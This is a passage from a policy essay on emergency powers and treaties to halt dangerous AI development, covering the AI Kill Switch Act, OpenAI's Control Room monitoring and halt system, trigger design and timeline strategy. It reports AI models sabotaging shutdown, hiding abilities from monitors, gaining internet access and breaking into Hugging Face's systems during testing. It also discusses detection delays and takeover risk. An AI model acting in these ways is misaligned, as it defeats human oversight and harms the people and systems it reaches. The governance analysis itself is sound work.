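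The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is a more detailed version. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored it in July (Roll Call, 2026). Large AI companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident", including a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. A company that ignored an order could pay up to $20 million a day. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

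The bill applies to companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. Read literally, it might not cover a new model that a company uses only internally, which could be the most dangerous one it has. The Secretary could close this gap through the annual updates to the definitions that the bill requires.

At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024, scientists from China and the West made a broader appeal for emergency-preparedness agreements between states. Under these agreements, national AI safety authorities would meet, work together and commit to registering models and disclosing information about them (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)). The plan also included contingency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in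 advance. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the recommendation that states prepare for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale". That wording suits people who disagree about T, but the scientists left governments to choose the tripwires and decide what should happen when one is crossed.

MIRI, which drafted the treaty limiting training compute, has also recommended research on an "off switch" for AI. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous development worldwide, and it would be built before governments decide whether to use it. Much of the work would be the chip tracking and inspection that a treaty needs anyway. A government could support this work without believing that a halt will ever be necessary.

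| Proposal | Power | Holder | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Pause a model's development | Member states, after a finding by safety institutes | Unacceptable risk in a model above the compute threshold | Not set |
| Chatham House contingency powers | Demand data, restrict operations, activate international channels | National governments | Conditions defined in advance | Restrictions are temporary, but with no set length |
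| AI Kill Switch Act | Stop output, cut off users, shut down | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Not set |
| Venice recommendation | Left to later agreements | National safety authorities, with an international body | Tripwires not yet chosen | Not set |

None of the four has a fixed end date, although this is the easiest part to write.

### A halt system inside one company

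In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a working system that centrally tracks research jobs in which a model generates output, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they either alert staff or pause the job, depending on the risk. Every job needs permission when it asks a model for output, so once Control Room has marked a job as stopped, its next request fails. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, all requests fail until it is working again.

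OpenAI had practical reasons to build this. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected halt. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has got online.

Other halts depend on human judgement, which is much slower. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the company's targets in August. An alert should appear within 30 minutes of suspicious activity reaching the monitoring system. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. A model could therefore act for about an hour before staff start a halt that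 takes 35 seconds. Faster detection would save far more time than a faster switch.

The rule for serious alerts is still a good one because under it uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas in international negotiations uncertainty usually leads to inaction.

Control Room differs from a power held by states because OpenAI defines the trigger, decides whether to act and chooses when to resume. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions. In the framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) points out that this promise is voluntary, though EU law requires leading developers to have such a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*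 also includes conditions for halting development, so OpenAI is not unusual in making this promise.

A company can stop only its own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. That decision did not oblige competitors to pause. A government can order every developer in its territory to pause, and can punish those that disobey. A treaty could extend the order to rival countries. OpenAI has promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

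Control Room also governs the output of models, and some training doesn't require model output. In pre-training, a model learns from existing text, so a government that wanted to stop a large pre-training run would need another way to do it. Even so, company systems like this could make a state's power to order a halt far more useful, because an order does little if engineers need a week to find all the jobs it covers.

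### Choosing the trigger

Training compute can act as a trigger before a dangerous model exists, because a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before starting it. But it is a poor measure of danger. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* start regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The review draws on work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, much faster than governments could ratify amendments.

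Capability tests are closer to what governments care about, but small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can test for every dangerous ability. The review also cites the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help someone build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may not be able to help either. Righetti suggests tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a weapon. Such a trial would be better evidence than a quiz, but it would take longer, and the model would keep improving in the meantime.

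Incidents are more persuasive than tests because something has visibly gone wrong, but they come late. Powers triggered by ten deaths cannot prevent those deaths, and an uncontrollable system might cause its first obvious incident when it is already too late to stop it. The bill partly avoids this problem by also counting sabotage and concealment, which can occur before anyone is hurt. However, it gives companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so a company that can stop a model in 35 seconds could wait two weeks to tell the government why it did so.

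Governments could instead vote on whether to act. They can then consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but they have to become willing to act during the crisis, which is the problem dormant powers are meant to solve. If a pause needs a majority in favour, training continues while governments are undecided. A rule that starts the pause unless a majority votes against it would reverse that default.

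A reasonable trigger can still activate emergency powers too late. Suppose a treaty requires governments to pause development when any model scores 50 out of 100 on a test of automated AI research, and experts think the danger begins at 70. Institutes run the test every six months. In January the best model scores 45, and scores are rising by five points a month. The best model reaches 50 in February, but the next test isn't until July, when it scores 75. The pause is therefore triggered a month after the model reached 70.

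With tests every three months, the trigger would fire in April at a score of 60, two months before scores reached the danger level of 70. If AI research doubled in speed, scores would rise by ten points a month and reach 70 in mid-March, so the April test would again come too late. A fixed testing schedule therefore becomes less reliable when AI research accelerates, which is also when a pause becomes more urgent.

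The same trigger can also raise false alarms. Suppose the institutes test 40 models a year, one of which is dangerous, with a test that catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average, it would produce about 1.95 false alarms a year (39 × 0.05) and 0.9 true ones, so more than two thirds of alarms would be false. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 86%. Requiring a second, independent test with the same accuracy to confirm the first would cut false alarms to about one every ten years, but would raise the chance of missing the dangerous model from 10% to 19%. In practice, the two tests would probably share some flaws, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than this.

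Finally, governments can dispute the result. An American institute might score a Chinese model at 53 while a Chinese institute scores it at 47, because they worded the questions differently. The review notes that the most revealing tests need deep access and security clearance, so institutes may be able to run them only on models from their own countries. The institute with the best evidence would then belong to the government with the most to lose from a pause.

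Existing triggers have already caused disputes. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, AI safety experts told Fortune that the company might already have crossed its own red lines. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. The bill would invite a similar dispute because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were being tested when they broke out, but red-teaming under the bill must take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government's could argue that it stopped applying when the agents escaped.

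Governments can reduce the harm from these mistakes by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. The bill asks the Secretary to consider graduated measures, which could start with slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities. A treaty could use a low score to trigger more frequent tests and a high one to trigger a pause. It could also require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want, so a disputed result would leave the pause in place.

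### Why automatic activation is hard between states

Automatic triggers can work within a legal system. Since the 2007–08 financial crisis, regulators have scored banks on how much damage their failure would do. As Wilkinson and colleagues describe, a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Regulators can punish a bank that refuses, but no authority has that power over the United States and China.

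Even if a treaty says that a pause begins automatically, each government still has to order its own companies to stop, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves that responsibility with the member states. The country ahead when the trigger fires has the most to lose by obeying, and may be the only one that knows the trigger has fired. A warning that AI is about to become extremely powerful could make winning the race look even more valuable, just when the treaty requires a pause.

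Governments could make the promise more credible by preparing to keep it. Each could pass a domestic law requiring its companies to stop when the trigger is met, so that a leader who wanted to break the promise would have to defy the law or change it publicly. They could also borrow the principle behind Control Room and design AI chips that stop working unless both governments regularly renew a permit, so that development would halt if either did nothing. But each country would be giving its rival the power to switch off much of its economy, and it is hard to imagine either accepting this soon.

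A short pause is easier to promise than an indefinite one. If the leading country is six months ahead, a one-month pause shortens its lead by at most a sixth, even if its rival keeps working. The leading country might accept that for a chance to check a warning and negotiate. A month is far too short to build an inspectorate, so the pause would be useful mainly if treaty texts and verification methods were nearly ready.

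### A declaration without a coordinated response

When COVID-19 appeared, the World Health Organization (WHO) already had a dormant capacity with all four parts. Its Director-General could declare a public health emergency of international concern and issue recommendations. The trigger was an extraordinary event that put other countries at risk and might require a coordinated response. The recommendations expired after three months unless the Director-General renewed them.

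The expert committee advising the Director-General met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. It met again a week later, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 8,000 confirmed cases worldwide. A much longer delay followed, as many governments did little during February, which an independent review later called a lost month.

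During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO could only make recommendations, which states were free to ignore. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how national responses differed. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, China imposed strict quarantines, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus and had early success. Governments also competed for vaccines and blamed one another for the outbreak. The official death toll is more than 7 million, while estimates of excess deaths range from about 19 million to 36 million.

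The declaration was of some use, because some governments did prepare early. But a warning has little effect if it doesn't oblige anyone to act. If the UN's scientific panel on AI declared an AI emergency tomorrow, it would be in the same position as WHO, but with fewer staff and no agreed procedure for making the declaration.

WHO's experience in 2009 shows the opposite danger. Several European governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared an influenza pandemic. WHO declared one that June, and the disease turned out to be milder than many had feared. France ordered 94 million doses and later cancelled 50 million. The automatic trigger worked as designed, but WHO's definition of a pandemic was based on how widely the virus had spread, not on how severe the disease was. A compute threshold could similarly activate emergency powers in response to a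 model that took a lot of compute to train but isn't dangerous.

### Sharing oil and releasing stocks

The International Energy Agency (IEA) holds stronger emergency powers in reserve than WHO does. Industrial countries founded it in 1974, after Arab producers cut off oil to some of them. Members that import oil must hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Under the founding agreement, if the group loses 7% of its normal supply, every member must cut demand by 7% and share the available oil. The agency's staff decide whether the loss has occurred, and the measures go ahead unless a special majority of governments votes to stop them.

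Few international agreements come this close to automatic activation, yet governments never used the sharing system in the agency's first fifty years. During the Iranian revolution of 1979, oil prices more than doubled, which caused most of the damage. But the trigger was based on lost supply, and the group's losses stayed below 7%. Sweden said its own losses had passed the limit and asked for help under a rule for individual countries, but the agency still didn't activate the formal system.

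In 1984 the members agreed on a more flexible arrangement that let them release stocks together before losses reached 7%. They used it five times between 1991 and 2022. On 11 January 1991, with war against Iraq likely, they approved a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available. They activated it within about a day of the first air strikes on 17 January. This was fast, but governments had had more than five months to prepare since Iraq invaded Kuwait.

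The oil reserves were useful even though the automatic trigger was not, because members had already bought the oil and only had to sell it once they wanted to act. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be registered chips, tested shutdown systems and inspectors who already have access to data centres. The comparison is limited because releasing oil lowers prices for every importing country and no member falls behind a rival by taking part, but pausing AI would require the leader to give up an advantage.

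Governments may therefore do better to make the preparations binding and leave the final decision to a fast vote. This gives up some certainty, but the IEA's experience suggests that automatic rules are less certain than they seem.

### Preventing abuse

A government that can shut down an AI company could also use that power to threaten a company it dislikes, help a competitor, or silence a popular service before an election. Roll Call reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block access to new Anthropic models temporarily. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the company had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. Governments can evidently improvise emergency powers from laws written for other purposes. A purpose-built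 power with a public trigger and a right of appeal could be safer, provided it replaces the improvised ones.

Wilkinson and colleagues want contingency powers to be subject to public scrutiny, limits enforced by judges and strict transparency rules. The Kill Switch bill partly meets these conditions. Orders must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report each one to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. However, the request for reconsideration goes to the same Secretary who issued the order, and it fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The order stays in force while the request is pending, which is sensible if the danger is real but does needless harm if it isn't.

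The missing end date is a more serious weakness. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year for over four decades. Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but it needs two thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto. A safer rule would make a shutdown order lapse after 30 days unless a court or the legislature extended it, so the government would have to keep justifying the order.

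An emergency order with a fixed expiry date can lapse while the AI model it covers is still dangerous. Some proposals use a condition instead, such as a ban that lasts until adequate control methods exist. If nobody ever finds such methods, the ban is permanent. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by letting the emergency order expire while keeping the individual model under ordinary licensing rules, which a company would have more time to challenge.

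Shutting down a model can also hurt people who depend on it. During the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, some British hospital trusts switched off their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. An order to stop a widely used AI model could disrupt hospitals in a similar way. The bill asks the Secretary to consider this risk, and the possible measures it lists include moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Research models usually have no outside users, so governments could justify a lower threshold for pausing them.

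### Keeping unused powers in working order

Unused emergency powers tend to decay. Staff leave, contact lists go out of date, and companies change their systems without checking that the shutdown procedure still works. Officials may also be reluctant to use a power for the first time, since they will get the blame if it causes more harm than the emergency. OpenAI's missed halt shows that an alert can work while the next step fails, even in a company with skilled engineers.

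Regular exercises are the obvious remedy. IEA members have rehearsed their emergency procedures since the 1970s, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar exercises for AI crises, including practice in explaining the situation to the public. Exercises on paper don't test whether an off switch works, so governments could also require each large developer to halt one real research job a few times a year, without warning the team running it, and measure how long this takes. The developer would lose a few hours of computing.

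Constant use is better still. Control Room checks permissions whenever a covered job requests output, so engineers should quickly notice if the check breaks. Oil reserves sit idle for years, but someone still has to count them and pay for storage. An international AI capacity could also stay active if the American and Chinese institutes exchanged test results every month and used their emergency channel for minor incidents. This would give them some practice in handling disagreements about a score before a pause depended on it.

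## How to divide effort when the arrival date is uncertain

Governments have to divide money and political attention among treaty drafts, inspectors and emergency powers before they know when transformative AI will arrive. Waiting for forecasters to agree won't help. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is upon us, when only crude responses remain possible. He also warns ministers against picking whichever credible forecast suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year has to plan for an eruption.

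Planning for the single most likely period is a mistake too. Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. By this forecast, a government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely period, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

### Three strategies and three arrival dates

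Governments could take only incremental steps, combine those steps with advance preparation, or rely on existing national laws and companies. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table uses the same dates, with invented percentages for the chance that a binding regime with inspections is working by each date.

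The percentages depend on two assumptions. The first is that the lag between being willing and having a regime is eight years for governments that have prepared nothing, and three years for governments that already have a treaty text, tested inspection methods and trained staff. The second is that the chance that the United States and China have become willing is 10% by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2032, 60% by 2037 and 70% by 2042. To have a regime by the end of 2035, unprepared governments must therefore be willing by the end of 2027, and prepared ones by the end of 2032.

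| Arrival | Incremental steps only | Incremental steps with advance preparation | Existing national and corporate structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0%; crisis channels and shared tests may still prevent accidents | 0%; drafts and chip registers may help leaders improvise | The only source of binding limits; rivalry restricts how far they go |
| End of 2035 | 10% | 40% | Can restrain companies at home, but foreign companies may have caught up |
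| End of 2045 | 60% | 70% | Weakest, because developers in more countries may be able to build dangerous systems |

Preparation raises the chance of a working regime by 30 percentage points in the 2035 case and 10 in the 2045 case, but doesn't change it in the 2027 case. If the 2027, 2035 and 2045 cases have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, preparation raises the overall chance from 22% to 37%. Twelve of those 15 points come from the 2035 case. For someone with much shorter timelines, who gives the dates 60%, 25% and 15%, preparation would still add 9 points.

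The result depends heavily on when governments become willing. If the chance by the end of 2032 were 15% instead of 40%, preparation would add only 5 points in the 2035 case. The result also depends on how much time preparation saves. If preparation cut the lag to six years instead of three, governments would have to be willing by the end of 2029. The chance of that is 22% if it rises steadily between 2027 and 2032, so the gain would fall from 30 points to 12. The table's figures leave out the possibility that early talks make governments willing sooner. Counting that effect would raise the figures for both treaty strategies, since both include the talks.

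### Where effort can change the outcome

Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the impact an effort would have if a particular timeline turned out to be true. The effort's value is the sum of its leverage under each timeline, weighted by how likely that timeline is. In the table, a treaty draft has almost no leverage if transformative AI arrives in 2027. A government that fears arrival in 2027 should therefore spend more on shutdown procedures and crisis channels, which could be ready by then, but it has no extra reason to spend on treaties.

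Some people give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify, because few others are preparing for them and because a fast transition makes an AI takeover more likely. Forethought accepts both points but adds that longer timelines leave more time to gather money, researchers and knowledge. It concludes that work to prevent a takeover probably has the highest leverage if the critical period is two to ten years away. Researchers and policymakers who can act immediately should focus on the early part of that range, and funders on the later part, because new projects can't absorb billions of dollars in a year.

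Forethought also estimates that the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if people avoided a takeover in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a fast transition could leave a few people with extreme power. On those figures, cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. These estimates involve guesses about future politics, so they are a poor basis for fine distinctions.

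A slow project can be worth starting even though it may finish too late. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes roughly five years, such as training an inspectorate, loses only about 20% of its expected value. Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time was four years away, which would make the loss more than half. That is a large loss, but Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that if somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

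Plans made for early arrival may also be useful later. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and better than long-timeline work transfers to short ones. This seems right for a chip register, which would help inspectors in 2045 as well as in 2029. It is less convincing for a fixed limit on training compute, which might be irrelevant by 2045.

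### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom presents open global investment as especially attractive if timelines are short. One or more companies would develop AGI, regulated by a host government, probably that of the United States, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or make foreigners sell. Even rival countries could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. The companies could reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, which would give governments a reason to accept it.

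Bostrom thinks this could start quickly for several reasons. Courts already enforce property and company law, while a new international organisation would have to work with untested rules. Private investors could supply the money. AI companies would resist the plan less than they would resist nationalisation or a UN project, and governments could add a treaty later. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, estimates that set-up would take months, compared with years for a project modelled on Intelsat or on CERN, the European physics laboratory, though many entries in that comparison are the site's own judgements. Bostrom thought in June 2025 that reality already roughly resembled the model. Anthropic's stock-market listing would bring it closer.

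American law also protects shareholders better than treaty partners. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it, but Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. Such promises are fragile. The United States promised Britain full nuclear cooperation after the war, but ended it in 1946, after their joint project had produced a bomb.

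However, the model is quick to set up partly because it settles only who owns the companies and leaves open the harder question of what they may build. Widely held shares don't stop a company from training a dangerous AI system. The host government's safety rules would have to do that, and Bostrom leaves their details out of his paper. He does suggest placing officials inside the companies or creating an oversight board so that urgent decisions needn't wait for new regulations, but the United States could do either without selling shares abroad.

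Foreign investment might still make a race less desperate, because countries with shares would profit even if an American company won. Bostrom accepts that this would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

In another objection, posted on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai argued that the model would legitimise huge rewards for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made catastrophe more likely. Dai had himself turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against punishing people retroactively for following the rules of the time, and that governments could tax very large gains more heavily.

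Another reader thought the United States couldn't credibly guarantee anything under President Trump. Bostrom pointed to continued foreign demand for American assets and to interest rates on 30-year government bonds, which were not especially high by historical standards. This is weak evidence for the promise his model needs, because investors may trust the United States to repay a loan and still doubt that it would leave alone a company whose technology could decide a war. Export controls have already forced Anthropic to withdraw models temporarily. China may be an even less suitable host, since it limits foreign investment and has considerable control over its companies, as Algon notes.

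The most serious objection concerns loss of control. Bostrom said every governance model faces the risk that an AI system seizes power on its own initiative, but under his, either the company or the host government could at least veto going ahead. A member of MIRI's technical governance team disagreed that every model faces this risk, since a halt would prevent anyone from building such a system. Bostrom agreed that people who want to stop AGI altogether should presumably choose a different model. His proposal is therefore more an alternative to an international AGI project than to a treaty that limits development.

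### A two-country deal, or domestic rules and export controls

The United States and China could also make a deal without creating an organisation. Each government would order its own companies to observe a limit, and would send engineers to check the other's data centres. They would not have to negotiate a secretariat, a budget or voting rights. The 1972 interim agreement on missiles worked this way, relying mostly on each side's satellites and other national equipment. Checking AI training requires much more access than counting missile silos, so verification would still limit how quickly the two countries could make a deal.

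The two countries would also need something to trade. At their 2024 meeting in Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States reject any deal that exchanges chips for promises about safety. If timelines are short, there is a good argument for this caution, because China could use the chips at once and the United States would struggle to check the promises. But rejecting such deals also rules out the concession that China wanted in Geneva.

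Domestic rules and export controls need no foreign consent, so a government can adopt them as soon as it is willing. They are most effective if transformative AI arrives soon. Forethought thinks an American company would very likely be first if it arrives in 2027, but China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead if it arrives in 2045. In the later case, an American law would have only about a 50% chance of covering the leading developer.

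Ord warns that by 2035 export controls may have helped China overtake the West in chips, by giving it a strong incentive and 13 years to build its own industry. He writes that the White House considered this effect when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. The controls could therefore be sensible if transformative AI arrives in 2028 but harmful if it arrives in 2035.

### Agreements that buy time

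An agreement could also delay transformative AI and so make T longer. The first step would be a simple limit with a short lag, L₁, and the second a full regime with a longer lag, L₂. If the limit delays transformative AI by D years, governments have to meet two deadlines:

**W + L₁ < T** and **W + L₂ < T + D**

Suppose transformative AI is five years away and governments become willing to act in year 2. A full regime takes six years to build, so it would start in year 8, three years too late. If a simple limit takes effect in year 3 and delays transformative AI by five years, to year 10, the full regime would be ready in time.

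A limit on training compute might delay advanced AI by less than five years. Under one of Cotra's assumptions, compute and better algorithms each normally contribute half of AI progress. Freezing compute would then halve the pace, so four remaining years would become eight. But if AI has already made algorithms improve three times as fast, they contribute three quarters of current progress, and freezing compute would stretch four years to only about five years and four months. The delay could be longer if a shortage of compute also slowed research on algorithms, or if the agreement restricted some of that research, as MIRI's draft does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says its proposal would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warns that advances in AI could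 weaken it.

In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Finke describes how such an agreement could end. In his example, the NATO countries and China accept a limit on training compute from the start. During the first five years, a new organisation works out the conditions under which members could safely raise the limit in steps. These conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If members can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

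Finke takes the idea of two stages from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Countries that joined the convention promised to study the problem and left binding cuts for later. Finke would have governments start with a binding limit on compute and settle the conditions for relaxing it later. He argues that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. The first binding ozone limits took effect more than four years after governments adopted the convention, and a delay that long would make a compute limit far harder to enforce.

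Conditions for relaxing a limit are hard to write, and none of the treaties Finke surveyed includes criteria for ending it entirely. A long period without AI accidents would be only weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Safety tests can also mislead. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any one of them getting harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. Members who relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early.

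Finke's time limit has another weakness. Extending the agreement beyond five years requires members' consent, so a government that wants to resume development can refuse. Its companies could spend the fifth year buying chips and preparing training runs. Keeping the limit on development in place until members agree to raise it would be safer, but governments might not sign an agreement that a rival could prolong indefinitely.

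A small group of countries could also ban frontier training outside a joint project of their own, as Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes with its "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few countries that are essential for making chips, and each would hold a kill switch for the project's data centres. The note includes a plain-English treaty text in case political opinion suddenly changes. But the project would train models perhaps three or ten times larger than companies otherwise would, which its author expects to bring AGI sooner. He accepts this because a project with no close competitor could pause at critical moments. If the monopoly failed, members would have shortened T and gained little in return.

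### The case for gradual work and an early coalition

Defenders of gradual work doubt that rivals will accept restrictions as a first step. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says a US-China dialogue might eventually cover red lines and limits on releasing models, but only after confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Until then, the two countries would share methods for handling a few narrow technical risks and discuss export controls in separate talks.

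This is probably a better description of how governments behave than Finke's example, but nobody knows how long it will take to build trust. If confidence-building began at the end of 2026 and took six years, a regime with a three-year lag would be ready at the end of 2035, the deadline in the medium case, and one with an eight-year lag would be ready at the end of 2040. Anyone who thinks trust must come first therefore has a strong reason to support preparing the later stages in the meantime.

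Other defenders would start without the United States and China. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both worked with the UN's advisory body, propose that committed states, scientists, civil society groups and companies begin building an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency would support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments train regulators, and provide a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks, but it would not license every model. It could build on an existing network of national AI institutes. Chesterman and Hall consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but don't want them to hold up the process at the outset.

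A coalition like this could shorten L by developing methods that the two powers might adopt later. But Chesterman's own warning that norms settled by small groups may spread too slowly also applies here. Countries outside the United States and China have only about 10% of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers, so even perfect compliance among them would leave the main developers unaffected.

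Coalitions can at least form quickly. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a body for global AI governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Less than ten weeks later, a separate initiative of 21 countries, including the Netherlands but not the United States or China, called for stronger oversight of the most powerful systems (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). In November, governments declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Separate groups can test ideas in parallel, but incompatible standards would make a later agreement harder.

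Some of these countries have more influence than their computing power suggests. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. Forethought lists threatening to withhold such equipment as one way other countries could pressure the United States, but admits that many of these demands look unlikely today. Persuasion is more realistic for now. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) describes Britain's G20 presidency as an opportunity to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but says Britain still needs the United States and China on board.

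### Using AI to speed up drafting and verification

The case for gradual plans would be stronger if AI made the later stages faster. A delegation could use it to compare a treaty text with dozens of national laws, predict objections and search for loopholes. Engineers could use it to design sensors and to find weaknesses in their own verification software by attacking it. Forethought suggests that AI tools for reasoning and coordination could help people identify policies that serve their interests and work together on them, though AI-generated misinformation could make consensus harder.

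These tools would do little to speed up parliamentary votes or the construction of a trusted data centre. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust an American model that found no flaws in an American sensor. Both sides could run their own models and compare the answers, which would be slower but easier to accept.

AI that speeds up verification research will probably speed up AI research too. Suppose governments become willing to build a verification regime in two years, the regime then needs three years of technical work and one year of politics, and transformative AI is seven years away. The regime would be ready in year 6, a year before transformative AI. If AI doubles the speed of all technical work, transformative AI arrives in year 3.5, but the regime isn't ready until year 4.5 because the political steps still take three years in total.

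AI tools therefore help a regime arrive in time only if they shorten W + L by more than they shorten T. AI companies could improve the odds by giving verification engineers early access to their strongest models and enough computing power to use them. Governments could fund this work now, when finishing it sooner would still leave time to build and test the equipment.
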